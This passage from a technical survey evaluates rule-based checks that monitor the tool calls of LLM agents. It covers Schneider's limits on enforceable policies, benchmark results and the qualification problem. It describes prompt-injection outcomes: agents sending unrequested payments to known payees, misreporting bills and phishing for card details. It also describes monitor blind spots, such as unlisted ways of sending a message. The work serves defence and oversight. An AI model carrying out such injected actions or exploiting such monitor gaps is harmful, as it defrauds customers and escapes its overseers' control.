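FORGE's graph records possible influence, which is broader than actual influence. Each message from the model counts as depending on everything the model received in the conversation. Once the agent has read both documents, the rule therefore blocks any email it tries to send outside the company from that conversation, even one that only confirms a meeting time.

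Rules that limit a total also need a record of earlier actions. Ten refunds of $50 may each be below the amount that needs approval even though their sum is far above it. A program can easily keep a running total for one tool, but Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems. Enforcing such a limit is harder when several agents and services share it.

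An agent can also do harm by what it tells someone. In Sankar and colleagues' tests of customer-service and travel agents, attacks whose harm lay entirely in the agent's reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the check and 30.2% with it, a much smaller reduction than for attacks that need a tool. Across all the areas they tested, 289 attacks succeeded despite the check. In 158 of these, the check had let through no tool calls, and in the other 131 it had let through only calls that read data without changing it. The agents had misreported bills, asked for passport or card details under a pretext, or given manipulated diagnoses.

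A program could intercept replies as well as tool calls, but it would need a predicate for "misleading", and there is rarely a recorded fact for that predicate to test. Fixed templates can partly solve this. Hong and colleagues suggest that after a cancellation the system should show a standard summary instead of one written by the model. Templates suit receipts and confirmations, but they cannot answer a patient's question about her medicine.

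### What a monitor can enforce in principle

All of these checks rely only on what has happened so far. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what that restriction implies for any mechanism that monitors a system's steps, has no information about its future or alternative behaviour, and stops the system when the next step would break the policy.

Write $\sigma$ for one run of the system, which may be infinite, and $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps. Let $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ mean that the run is acceptable. A monitor of this type can enforce a policy $P$ only if three conditions hold:

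1. The policy judges each run separately. A system with a set of possible runs $\Pi$ satisfies the policy exactly when every run in the set is acceptable: $P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat{P}(\sigma)$.
2. No later step can repair a violation. If a finite run $\tau$ is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it: $\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma:\ \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps: $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$.

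Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that no monitor of this type can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

His example of a qualifying rule is "send no message after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the system reads a file. In the "file read" state it accepts every step except sending, so it stops the system just before the first forbidden message. A violation would be visible at a definite step, and nothing the system did afterwards could undo it.

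"A customer who has paid must receive the service" does not qualify. A run that ends straight after the payment is unacceptable, but it becomes acceptable if it continues and the service follows, which breaks the second condition. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule by blocking every seller action except delivery once the customer has paid, but the seller can still choose not to act. To guarantee that no customer pays without receiving the service, the monitor would have to prevent the payment.

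The airline's rules divide in the same way. "Never refund a trip that the customer has partly flown" is a safety property, but "Every customer who is entitled to a refund receives one" is not. An agent can break the second rule by ignoring a customer, and a legality check can't prevent this because there is no proposal to refuse.

Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If the airline must pay within seven days, a violation becomes visible on the eighth day. The monitor still can't prevent the violation, because it would have to stop the clock. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the system. Basin et al. (2012) refine his setting by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the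 passing of time. A mechanism that can insert its own actions, such as paying the refund on the seventh day, can enforce some rules that a mechanism limited to stopping actions can't.

The theorem also explains why Tether and FORGE produce false denials. A secret influenced an email if the email would have been different had the secret been different. Checking this involves runs that did not take place, so a ban on information flow fails the first condition. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that implies the ban, such as "send nothing outside after reading the secret". Schneider warns that stricter rules may exclude acceptable behaviour. At the extreme, a monitor can avoid violating any safety property by refusing everything.

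Even for a safety property, the monitor has to recognise the forbidden step. Schneider notes that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the predicate for "send" must include them all. If the predicate omits one, the two-state monitor above could wrongly permit a message sent that way while following its rule exactly.

### How much of a written policy can rules cover?

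Two recent studies counted requirements in existing policies and got very different figures. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, first examined 80 public tests of AI agents' security and safety. They looked for *verifiable* requirements, meaning ones specific enough to check against an agent's actions, and found none in 85% of the tests. In 61% of the tests, the agent gets no safety or security instructions, and the designers expect it to apply common sense. For example, one test requires an agent to refuse to forge a passport, although it was never instructed to refuse such requests. Another 24% state only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

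Only seven tests clearly had verifiable requirements. Five of these have rules that apply to all of an agent's tasks, and all five concern agents with a narrow job, such as airline service. None of the 55 tests of general-purpose agents has such rules. A test designer may care less about explicit rules than a company would, so the 85% figure is better evidence of researchers' habits than of commercial practice. Still, most published tests contain nothing that a rule author could encode.

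The researchers then analyzed three policies sentence by sentence. Two came from tests with verifiable rules, τ²-bench and CAR-bench, the second of which covers voice assistants in cars. The third was for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. That test had no such policy, so the researchers had language models generate one. After removing sentences that were not requirements on the agent, the researchers judged whether a program could enforce each remaining one.

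| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) need only simple measures. Most of these are a test of the arguments against the database before the tool runs, and the others are a fixed format, a built-in confirmation step or a template for the reply. The remaining five, all in the medical policy, need rules about the order of events or the flow of information. That policy is artificial and heavily affects the combined figure of 74%, which rises to 86% (59 of 69) without it. The sample is small either way, but it suggests that a company with a narrow agent and a detailed policy can encode most of the policy with simple measures.

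The requirements that programs could not enforce fell into four groups:

- **Style and manner.** The medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgements.
- **Invented information.** The airline agent should give customers only information that comes from them or from its tools.
- **Following a procedure.** When booking a flight, the agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
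- **Common sense.** The airline's rule against offering compensation unasked belongs here, because somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

Most of these concern what the agent says, where a program has few recorded facts to use. The rule about procedure may be harder to check than an ordinary rule about earlier events, because its steps are questions in a conversation and may leave no tool call behind. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking between separate agents, so that the second can't start until the first has finished. This would make the rule enforceable, but it would require redesigning the system.

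In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files for programming agents, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, from 64 popular software projects. They used language models to divide the files into 2,116 statements and label each one, and people checked a sample of 100. The models labelled 1,361 statements as policies, meaning that they require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does, and the rest as descriptions, such as which programming language a project uses.

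A computer system could observe compliance with 1,127 of the policies (83%). For 38% of all policies, a program would have to inspect a file's contents. Another 29% concern a single event, such as one command, and 16% depend on several events, such as running the tests before saving a change. The remaining 17% concern the agent's reasoning or how it communicates.

However, only 26.4% of the 1,127 observable policies are specific enough to enforce as written. That is about 22% of all the policies. Another 64.2% refer to something that differs between projects, and 9.4% depend on the current task. These examples from the study show what may be missing:

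| Instruction | What a program must observe | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Never push to main directly." | One command | Nothing |
| "Prefer const over let." | The contents of a file | Nothing |
| "Never modify upstream source code." | A change to a file | Which files count as upstream |
| "Run the full test suite before committing." | The order of two commands | Which command runs the tests |
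| "Do not update dependencies without approval." | One command | Whether the user has approved it |

Policies that depend on several events are the least complete, since 95% of them need information from outside the text. Such policies appear in 81% of the projects.

The gap between 74% and 26.4% comes mainly from what each study counted. For the 74%, Hong and colleagues asked whether an engineer who knows the tools and the database could write a working check, and they wrote the checks themselves. The 26.4% is the share of observable policies whose text alone supplies every command, path and pattern. Many of the airline's rules would probably fail that standard too. For example, "If any portion of the flight has already been flown" omits which database field records a departure. The 74% is better compared with the 83% of policies that a system could observe, although observing is a weaker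 condition, because a program may detect a change to a file but have no good test for whether the change was allowed.

The policies also come from different settings. An airline's service agent has 14 tools and one database, so an engineer only has to work out once what "flown" refers to. A programming agent has a command line and moves between projects, and "the full test suite" means something different in each one, so someone has to specify it every time. In ActPlane, the agent can do this. Policies that depend on the task need more than complete knowledge of the project, because they rely on facts, such as the user's approval, that do not exist until the work has begun.

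## How well do the checks work for AI agents with written policies?

In published tests, legality checks stop nearly all the violations their rules describe. Their effect on the agent's ordinary work varies much more. Adding a check raised the share of tasks that agents completed by 24 percentage points in one experiment and lowered it by 76 points in another. Much of the difference comes from the tools and the tasks, but some comes from mistakes in turning the written policy into rules.

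### Turning a written policy into rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their four airline checks by hand. Yu and colleagues had a language model draft the rules for NOMOS and recorded how often the drafts were defective. NOMOS compiles a policy in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to choose each rule's condition from a list that people prepared in advance, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and name the tools that the rule covers. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
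3. A program tests the proposals against the list of tools and the arguments they accept. It repairs or rejects defective proposals, then keeps the ones that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. A program writes the surviving rules to a file, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The retail policy requires the agent to begin by authenticating the customer, by finding her user ID from either her email address or her name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated her. This included the two look-up tools needed to authenticate her, so no retail conversation could have got past the first step. The testing program found the mistake by comparing the tools the rule blocked with the tools that could satisfy its condition. It then exempted only the two look-ups from the rule.

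Such defects were common, especially in the airline rules:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool and the program cannot narrow it | A rule about compensation that names no tool | 11 | 2 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool does not have | The insurance condition for cancellations, applied to flight changes | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | Authentication at an airline that has no authentication tool | 5 | 0 |
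| The rule demands confirmation for a look-up | The customer must approve a flight-status query | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | The authentication rule above | 0 | 4 |
| All defective proposals | | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

These figures count proposals from all five attempts, many of them duplicates. Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained at the end.

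To find out what the tests prevent, Yu and colleagues drew another batch of proposals and switched all the tests off. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model also produced faulty rules. Six of its 91 airline proposals read an argument that the tool lacks, and one of its finished rules would have refused every call to the airline's tools. The tests examine one rule at a time, so they would pass two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

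### Replaying old conversations

Some rules match the tools but still get the policy wrong. The telecom policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending the customer a payment request. In an early set of telecom rules, NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests *while* a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed the tests because the tool existed and had the right arguments.

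Yu and colleagues caught this rule by running the new rules over every tool call in recorded conversations where an agent had worked without any check. For each rule and tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have refused in conversations where the agent completed its task. A sensible rule should rarely refuse calls in successful runs, but this one would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%).

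The same condition applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool. The right repair was to remove the payment tool from the rule, because deleting the whole rule would also have removed a good restriction.

Replay is an attractive precaution because it needs no model calls or specially written test cases, but it only catches rules that are wrong nearly all the time. Yu and colleagues flag a combination when it refuses at least 90% of calls in successful runs. They could not safely set the threshold much lower, because the airline's confirmation rule would have refused five of the six bookings in such runs. Most of these refusals came from agents making a second change after a single "yes" from the customer. The benchmark counted these runs as successful, although the policy arguably requires a new confirmation for the second change.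 With the threshold this high, replay would miss a rule that wrongly refuses one legitimate request in ten. It also cannot check rules for a tool that no agent has used yet, because there are no transcripts to replay.

### What model-written rules miss

Drafted rules can fail by leaving things out as well as by refusing too much. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) also measured how much model-written rules omit in *AGENTSPEC*. AgentSpec is a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent must ask the user.

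The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model a few examples and had it write rules for simulated household robots. Of the cases these rules flagged, 95.56% were hazardous (*precision*), and the rules flagged 70.96% of all hazardous cases (*recall*). Hand-written rules in the same language eliminated the hazardous actions in all ten categories the researchers tested.

The results for other agents also suggest that hand-written rules work better than rules generated by o1. The o1 rules identified 87.26% of risky code, while hand-written rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions. For self-driving cars, the o1 rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios, and the hand-written rules prevented it in all eight. Rules generated by newer models would probably miss fewer cases.

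### Measuring violations

Yu and colleagues tested the finished NOMOS rules on an agent running Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. The agent attempted the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench five times each and the 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without the check. Because scoring NOMOS with its own rules would have been circular, the researchers measured violations by replaying the agent's calls against separate reference rules they had written by hand, 16 for airline and 11 for retail.

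Without the check, 66.3% of the agent's changes to the airline database broke a reference rule (234 of 353), compared with 2.6% with the check (3 of 116). In retail, the rate fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582). The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the check, but the retail agent made almost as many as before, so its lower rate did not come from making fewer changes.

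Most refusals enforced the requirement to get the customer's confirmation, and the policy is somewhat unclear about what counts as confirmation. The reference rules require a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rates without the check drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the rates with it become 2.6% and 5.3%. The check still helps a great deal under this reading, but the agent without it looks much safer than under the strict reading.

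A violation rate counts only violations of rules that someone has written down. If a clause is missing from both the check and the reference rules, the rate will not change however often agents break it.

This happened in the NOMOS experiment. Measured against the first set of nine retail reference rules, the violation rate with the check was only 3.3%. Yu and colleagues then audited the reference rules on a sample of 160 airline and retail calls, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge each call against the clauses that the rules were supposed to cover. Its verdicts differed from those of the rules 77 times. In 30 of these cases, Claude's verdict was factually wrong. For example, it classed bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour cancellation rule. Another 43 differences were about interpretation, mostly of what counts as confirmation, and one remained unresolved.

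The other three exposed real gaps. In one case the agent had sent a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. In the other two it had exchanged an item for the identical item. The researchers added a reference rule for each problem and scored the same recordings again, and the rate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. NOMOS had no rule for either problem, and the two account for 21 of the 40 retail violations it let through. More gaps are likely, since its rules come from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy.

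The check and the reference rules can also share a mistake. The airline does not let customers change basic economy flights, but it lets them move to a better cabin on the same flights. The NOMOS rule and the hand-written reference rule blocked these cabin changes too. The researchers compared the two sets of rules on 228 airline calls that NOMOS would have refused, and the reference rules agreed with every refusal. A separate review of refusals, using the model judge and the database records, found at least four cabin changes that should have been allowed.

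The same caution applies to studies that report no violations. Hong and colleagues report zero violations for guarded agents because their checks reject every call that would count as one. The rates for unguarded agents are the informative ones, since there the checks recorded violations without blocking them. Without checks, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in 21% of runs as an in-car assistant and in 23% as a medical-records assistant with eight dedicated tools. When simulated users tried to provoke a violation in the medical test, the rate was 62%.

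Sankar and colleagues likewise found that their check, LeanGuard, let through none of the calls their rules forbid. In 1,390 runs without it, five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not establish afterwards whether the customer had confirmed each change. Thirty-three is a fairly small number, which suggests that some of the older figures for unguarded agents overstate how often a check will be needed in practice.

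### When checks raise task success

On the airline part of τ²-bench, agents usually completed more tasks with a check than without one, even though the check could refuse their actions. The table gives the share of tasks completed without and with a check. The studies used different versions of the tasks and different simulated customers, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable.

| Study | Agent model | Airline | Retail |
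|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% → 42.0% | |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 71.6% | |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o | 36% → 48% | |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-5 | 68% → 70% | |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% → 46.8% | |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% |
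| Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 82.9% → 86.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% → 81.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | 68.8% → 71.2% | 73.9% → 66.0% |

Several of these differences could be chance, including both of Hong and colleagues' airline results. The gain for GPT-4o mini is the best supported, because Reddy and colleagues repeated that experiment with 15 new runs of each task and got almost the same result, a rise from 30.8% to 43.1%. The two results for GPT-5.2 are also encouraging, because two groups wrote their rules separately and found similar starting scores and gains of 10 and 15 points.

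The gains arise because the airline's tools allow actions that its policy forbids. An agent without checks that cancels a non-refundable ticket fails the task, because it usually cannot undo the change and the final database is wrong. If a check blocks the cancellation, the database stays unchanged and the agent can still complete the task.

The improvement appears in the tasks where the check refuses something, as it should if this explanation is right. With the four checks by Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1% in the 26 of 50 tasks where the checks intervened. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Palumbo and colleagues found the same pattern with FORGE. In the 33 combinations of an airline task and a model where FORGE blocked at least one action, success rose by 31 points on average.

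Checks also make agents more consistent. GPT-4o mini completed 8% of the airline tasks on all five attempts without checks, and 26% with the four checks. Consistency may matter more to a company than the average completion rate, since each customer gets a single attempt.

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain from the four checks to the cancellation check. All 161 of its refusals were correct, compared with only 5% of the baggage check's. In a larger set of five checks, removing the cancellation check lowered success by two points, while removing any one of the others raised it by three to six. A two-point drop is weak evidence that one check produced a 12-point gain, but the comparison shows fairly clearly that adding checks does not always help.

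Part of the airline improvement also comes from tasks that the agent should refuse, where the right outcome is to change nothing. With the NOMOS check, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 117 of its 250 airline runs but made only 28 database changes in total, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. An airline whose customers mostly make legitimate requests should expect a smaller benefit.

Hong and colleagues also found gains outside airlines. GPT-5's success rose from 59% to 72% on the in-car assistant test and from 59% to 67% on the medical one. They suggest that the error message helps because it gives the agent a reason for the refusal, and the agent can then try something else.

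### When checks lower task success

The retail tools have their own safeguards, and a second check in front of them can make mistakes. When Reddy and colleagues tested a set of retail checks on eight tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be chance, but the researchers traced most of it to a bug that kept rejecting a faulty call after the agent had corrected it, even though the tool would have accepted the correction.

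The largest retail loss in the table, about eight points, comes from Sankar and colleagues. They made some rules stricter than the written policy, including one that limits how often an agent may modify an order. That rule helped stop 158 retail calls, so it may account for part of the loss.

The benchmark's score also overstates how well retail agents perform without the check, because some violations, such as a second change after a single confirmation, leave the database in the expected state. In the NOMOS experiment, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs without the check contained a violation. If only runs without violations count as successes, the check raised retail success from 41.0% to 47.8%. That gain almost disappears if one confirmation may cover several changes.

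A refusal helps only if the agent can find a permitted way forward. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly ran into the same check and failed all five attempts. The wording of the refusal makes some difference. Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with ones that name the broken rule and add a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Across all three parts of τ²-bench, the Qwen models completed 72.7% of tasks without a check, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in only 9.1% of cases with explanations, compared with 5.5% after bare refusals.

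Some refused calls need only a small correction that a program can find. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that looks for a nearby version of a refused call and proves that the rules allow it. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 calls refused because of a wrong argument, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method instead of another one. The researchers ran the search only on recorded refusals, so nobody yet knows how much it would help a working agent.

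In a well-defined workflow, agents can recover from a refused action almost every time. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that search US drug labels for evidence that a medicine causes a particular health problem. Each agent must obtain a supervisor's approval before it queries the label database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. When FORGE refused a query, the agent requested approval and tried again, which lengthened the average trial from 59 to 67 seconds.

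A model judge can improve task success about as much as rules can. With the judge that Yu and colleagues rebuilt, the agent completed 47.2% of airline tasks, compared with 47.6% under the NOMOS rules. With a small local model as the judge, the agent was much less consistent, completing 16% of the tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% under the rules. Speed, cost and predictability are therefore stronger reasons than task success to choose rules over a strong judge in this setting.

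### Stopping attacks and refusing legitimate work

The checks reduce success on legitimate tasks much more when the rules have to stop prompt injection. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on seven parts of DTap, a public collection of attacks on agents in areas such as travel, finance and medicine. Attacks that reached the agent directly succeeded in 57.9% of runs without the check and 5.9% with it. For attacks hidden in material that the agent reads, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

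Most of that loss resulted from the permissions the researchers gave the agents, which let them read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. The agents therefore couldn't make any bookings or trades, legitimate or fraudulent, and success on legitimate tasks in travel, finance and law fell to zero. In the medical part, the check blocked patient registration, so nearly every later step failed too. Without the medical part, success on legitimate tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

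The low attack rates in most areas are thus weak evidence of how well the rules separate good changes from bad ones, because the check refused nearly all changes. Telecom is the exception. Its legitimate tasks rarely need a change, and success on them stayed at about 75% while the rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A company can get this result wherever its agent only has to look things up.

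NOMOS shows the cost of a finer rule. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four parts, with some knowledge of the attacks. The main rule allows the agent to act only on targets that the user has named, such as a recipient, a web address or a file. For bank payments, it also accepts anyone already in the transaction history. These are the results with Gemma 4 26B:

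| Part of AgentDojo | Successful attacks, without → with the check | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The rule blocks more legitimate actions in workplace chat than in banking because the tasks differ. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid that person before. In workplace chat, a user may ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to find the article's address in a message, and an attacker's link would arrive in the same way. The rule refuses both links because it checks only whether the user named the target, and no adjustment within the rule would separate them.

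A rule that uses more facts can block attacks while allowing more legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, adding each to a simple defence that repeats the user's request after every batch of tool results. With that defence alone, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs and the agent completed 83.7% of legitimate tasks. Adding a strict policy that forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text reduced attack success to 0.6% and task completion to 33.2%. Their own policy, which takes into account whether the user asked for the particular action and where its target came from, reduced attack success to 0.9% and task completion to 62.5%. This completion rate is nearly twice that of the strict policy, but 21 percentage points below that of the simple defence alone.

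Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, has a language model write new rules for every request, and a program then enforces them on each tool call. Shi and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0% and lowered the success rate on legitimate tasks by only three percentage points. When Yu and colleagues reran it on the benchmark's banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B writing the rules, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, and the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%.

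Twelve of the 16 successful attacks in that rerun came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the account. The rules for those requests could not specify the recipient, so the attacker's account number passed. The fixed NOMOS rule blocked the attacker in both tasks. In one of them it also blocked the real payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

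The zero success rate for banking attacks with NOMOS also leaves out some payments that customers never requested, because AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it reaches the attacker's goal. In 8 of the 288 attack runs, the planted text caused the agent to pay somebody in the customer's transaction history instead. The same thing happened in 11 of 140 runs with Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of $41,250. In one of those tasks, the customer had only asked a question, and the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments. All of these payments satisfied the policy as written because every recipient was a known payee.

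## Why do rules fail in situations their authors did not foresee?

The banking rule that let an agent send $40,000 to a known payee checked whether the customer had dealt with the recipient before, but not whether she had asked for the payment. Rules often fail like this in a *novel situation*, one whose relevant features the people who wrote the rules did not consider.

An airport closure creates several novel situations at once for the booking agent. Suppose volcanic ash closes an airport at six in the morning. The airline's managers decide to refund anyone who was due to use it that day and no longer wants to travel, but nobody changes the agent's rules. The database still shows the flights as open for sale, because the airline hopes that some will leave in the evening. Four invented customers then run into different problems:

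- One customer has a five-day-old economy ticket from the closed airport and no insurance. The program refuses to cancel it, because no predicate records whether an airport is open.
- Another customer's flight will land 200 kilometres from its destination, where a coach will meet the passengers. The policy allows cancellation if the airline has cancelled the flight, and "cancelled" has no settled meaning for a flight that goes somewhere else.
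- A passenger was already in the air when the airport closed, and her plane turned back and landed where it had started. She has flown part of the trip, so the policy clearly forbids a refund. The purpose of that rule is presumably to stop people from reclaiming the price of a journey they have made, and she has made none.
- A passenger with a basic economy ticket wants to leave on another flight. The managers' closure notice tells agents to move every stranded passenger to the next flight with a free seat, but the standing policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. The two rules conflict.

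Adding a predicate for closed airports would allow the economy customer's refund, but it would not settle whether a diverted flight counts as cancelled. The passenger whose plane turned back would still fail the rule about flown trips.

### Two customers with the same recorded facts

Better drafting cannot repair a rulebook that lacks the relevant fact. To see why, write $\phi(x)$ for the values that the rules' predicates take in situation $x$, and $g$ for the rulebook that turns those values into a verdict. The argument has four steps:

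1. The verdict depends only on the values of the predicates: $D(x) = g(\phi(x))$.
2. Two situations $x$ and $y$ can agree on every predicate: $\phi(x) = \phi(y)$.
3. The check then gives both the same verdict: $D(x) = D(y)$.
4. If the action should run in $x$ but not in $y$, one of the two verdicts is wrong.

All the airline's predicates have the same values for the economy customer at the closed airport as for a customer who has the same kind of ticket from an open airport and has simply changed her mind. The program refuses both, which is wrong for the stranded customer, but allowing both would be wrong for the other one. Sankar and colleagues' soundness theorem doesn't prevent this error, because the program applies its rules correctly in both cases.

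*AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a system for building tests of such checks, illustrates the argument with a gap that is easy to close. Its guard can use the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state of the system and the tool's description. In the accompanying benchmark, every forbidden call uses a tool that the agent is allowed to use for other purposes. A guard that read only the tool's name would therefore treat a transfer above the limit like one below it, and would need to read the amount to tell them apart.

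The two airline customers' messages might also distinguish them, since the stranded one will probably mention the ash. However, anyone can write that an airport is closed, and *AgentPolicyForge* assumes that an attacker controls the request. A human clerk with only the six predicates would do no better than the program, but a clerk can also look up the news.

Refusing the stranded customer was correct according to the written policy, which doesn't list closed airports as a ground for giving her the money. Whether the refusal was also a false denial depends on who has authority over the rulebook. Here the airline's managers do, and they want her to have the money, so it was a false denial. If the rule were a statute, a court might decide instead.

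### A thousand requests during the closure

Suppose the agent sends the check 1,000 cancellation requests on the day of the closure. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Requests | Number | Right verdict | Check's verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy gives a ground for cancelling, such as a business-class ticket (90 of these) | 240 | Allow | Allow | 0 |
| Old, uninsured economy bookings from open airports | 360 | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |
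| Old, uninsured economy bookings from the closed airport | 340 | Allow | Refuse | 340 false denials |
| Economy passengers whom the airline has moved into business class free of charge, on condition that they give up their refund | 60 | Refuse | Allow | 60 false permissions |

The check makes 400 errors, and no other rulebook with the same predicates could make fewer. It can't distinguish between the 700 economy bookings, so it must either refuse them all and make 340 errors or allow them all and make 360. It also can't distinguish the 90 passengers who bought business class from the 60 who received it free, which adds at least 60 errors. Deciding at random wouldn't reduce the expected number of errors in either group.

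Default deny produced the 340 false denials as intended, since no permit rule covers closed airports. It has no effect on the 60 false permissions, because the airline has a permit rule for business class. Whoever wrote that rule assumed that anyone in business class had paid for a flexible ticket, which was true until the airline gave seats away.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026) showed the same weakness in *ToolGuardian* by deliberately removing rules. They tested checks on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and eight with a sequence of actions. Without its rules about sequences, one check still judged all 12 single actions correctly but let four harmful sequences through. The removed rules cover, for example, an agent that reads customer records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside site for sharing code.

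### Why authors leave relevant facts out

Rules fail partly through carelessness, but even a careful author cannot state every condition a rule depends on. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, a traveller needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. An author can keep adding such conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and a reader will still be able to think of another. The rule for business-class refunds also has unstated conditions, including that the passenger paid for her seat.

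McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of the same paper, illustrates this with an old puzzle about getting six people across a river in a boat that holds two. Someone hearing the puzzle proposes walking to a bridge. Told there isn't one, he suggests a helicopter. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's text rules out none of these possibilities, and however many sentences were added to exclude them, others would remain.

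People get round the problem by assuming that nothing unmentioned interferes, and McCarthy expressed that assumption in logic. Let $A(P)$ be the stated facts, where $P(x)$ means that $x$ prevents the crossing. For any candidate predicate $\Phi$, *circumscription* adds

$$A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x)) \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

If $\Phi$ fits the stated facts and includes only things that prevent the crossing, then nothing outside $\Phi$ prevents it. This means that the only obstacles are those the stated facts require. If the facts mention no leak, the reasoner concludes that the boat is usable, but this conclusion no longer follows once somebody adds that the boat leaks. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding premises never removes a conclusion.

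McCarthy noted that someone solving a river-crossing puzzle can assume the stated facts include everything relevant, but at a real river this is a conjecture. A permit rule rests on the same conjecture. When the program allows a cancellation because no listed obstacle applies, it treats the list as complete, and a new fact can change the verdict only if a predicate checks for it.

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A contract is *incomplete* if it does not specify what the parties should do in every possible situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) write that human contracts are "usually, and maybe necessarily," incomplete. They compare these contracts with an AI system's reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour and may differ from what people actually value.

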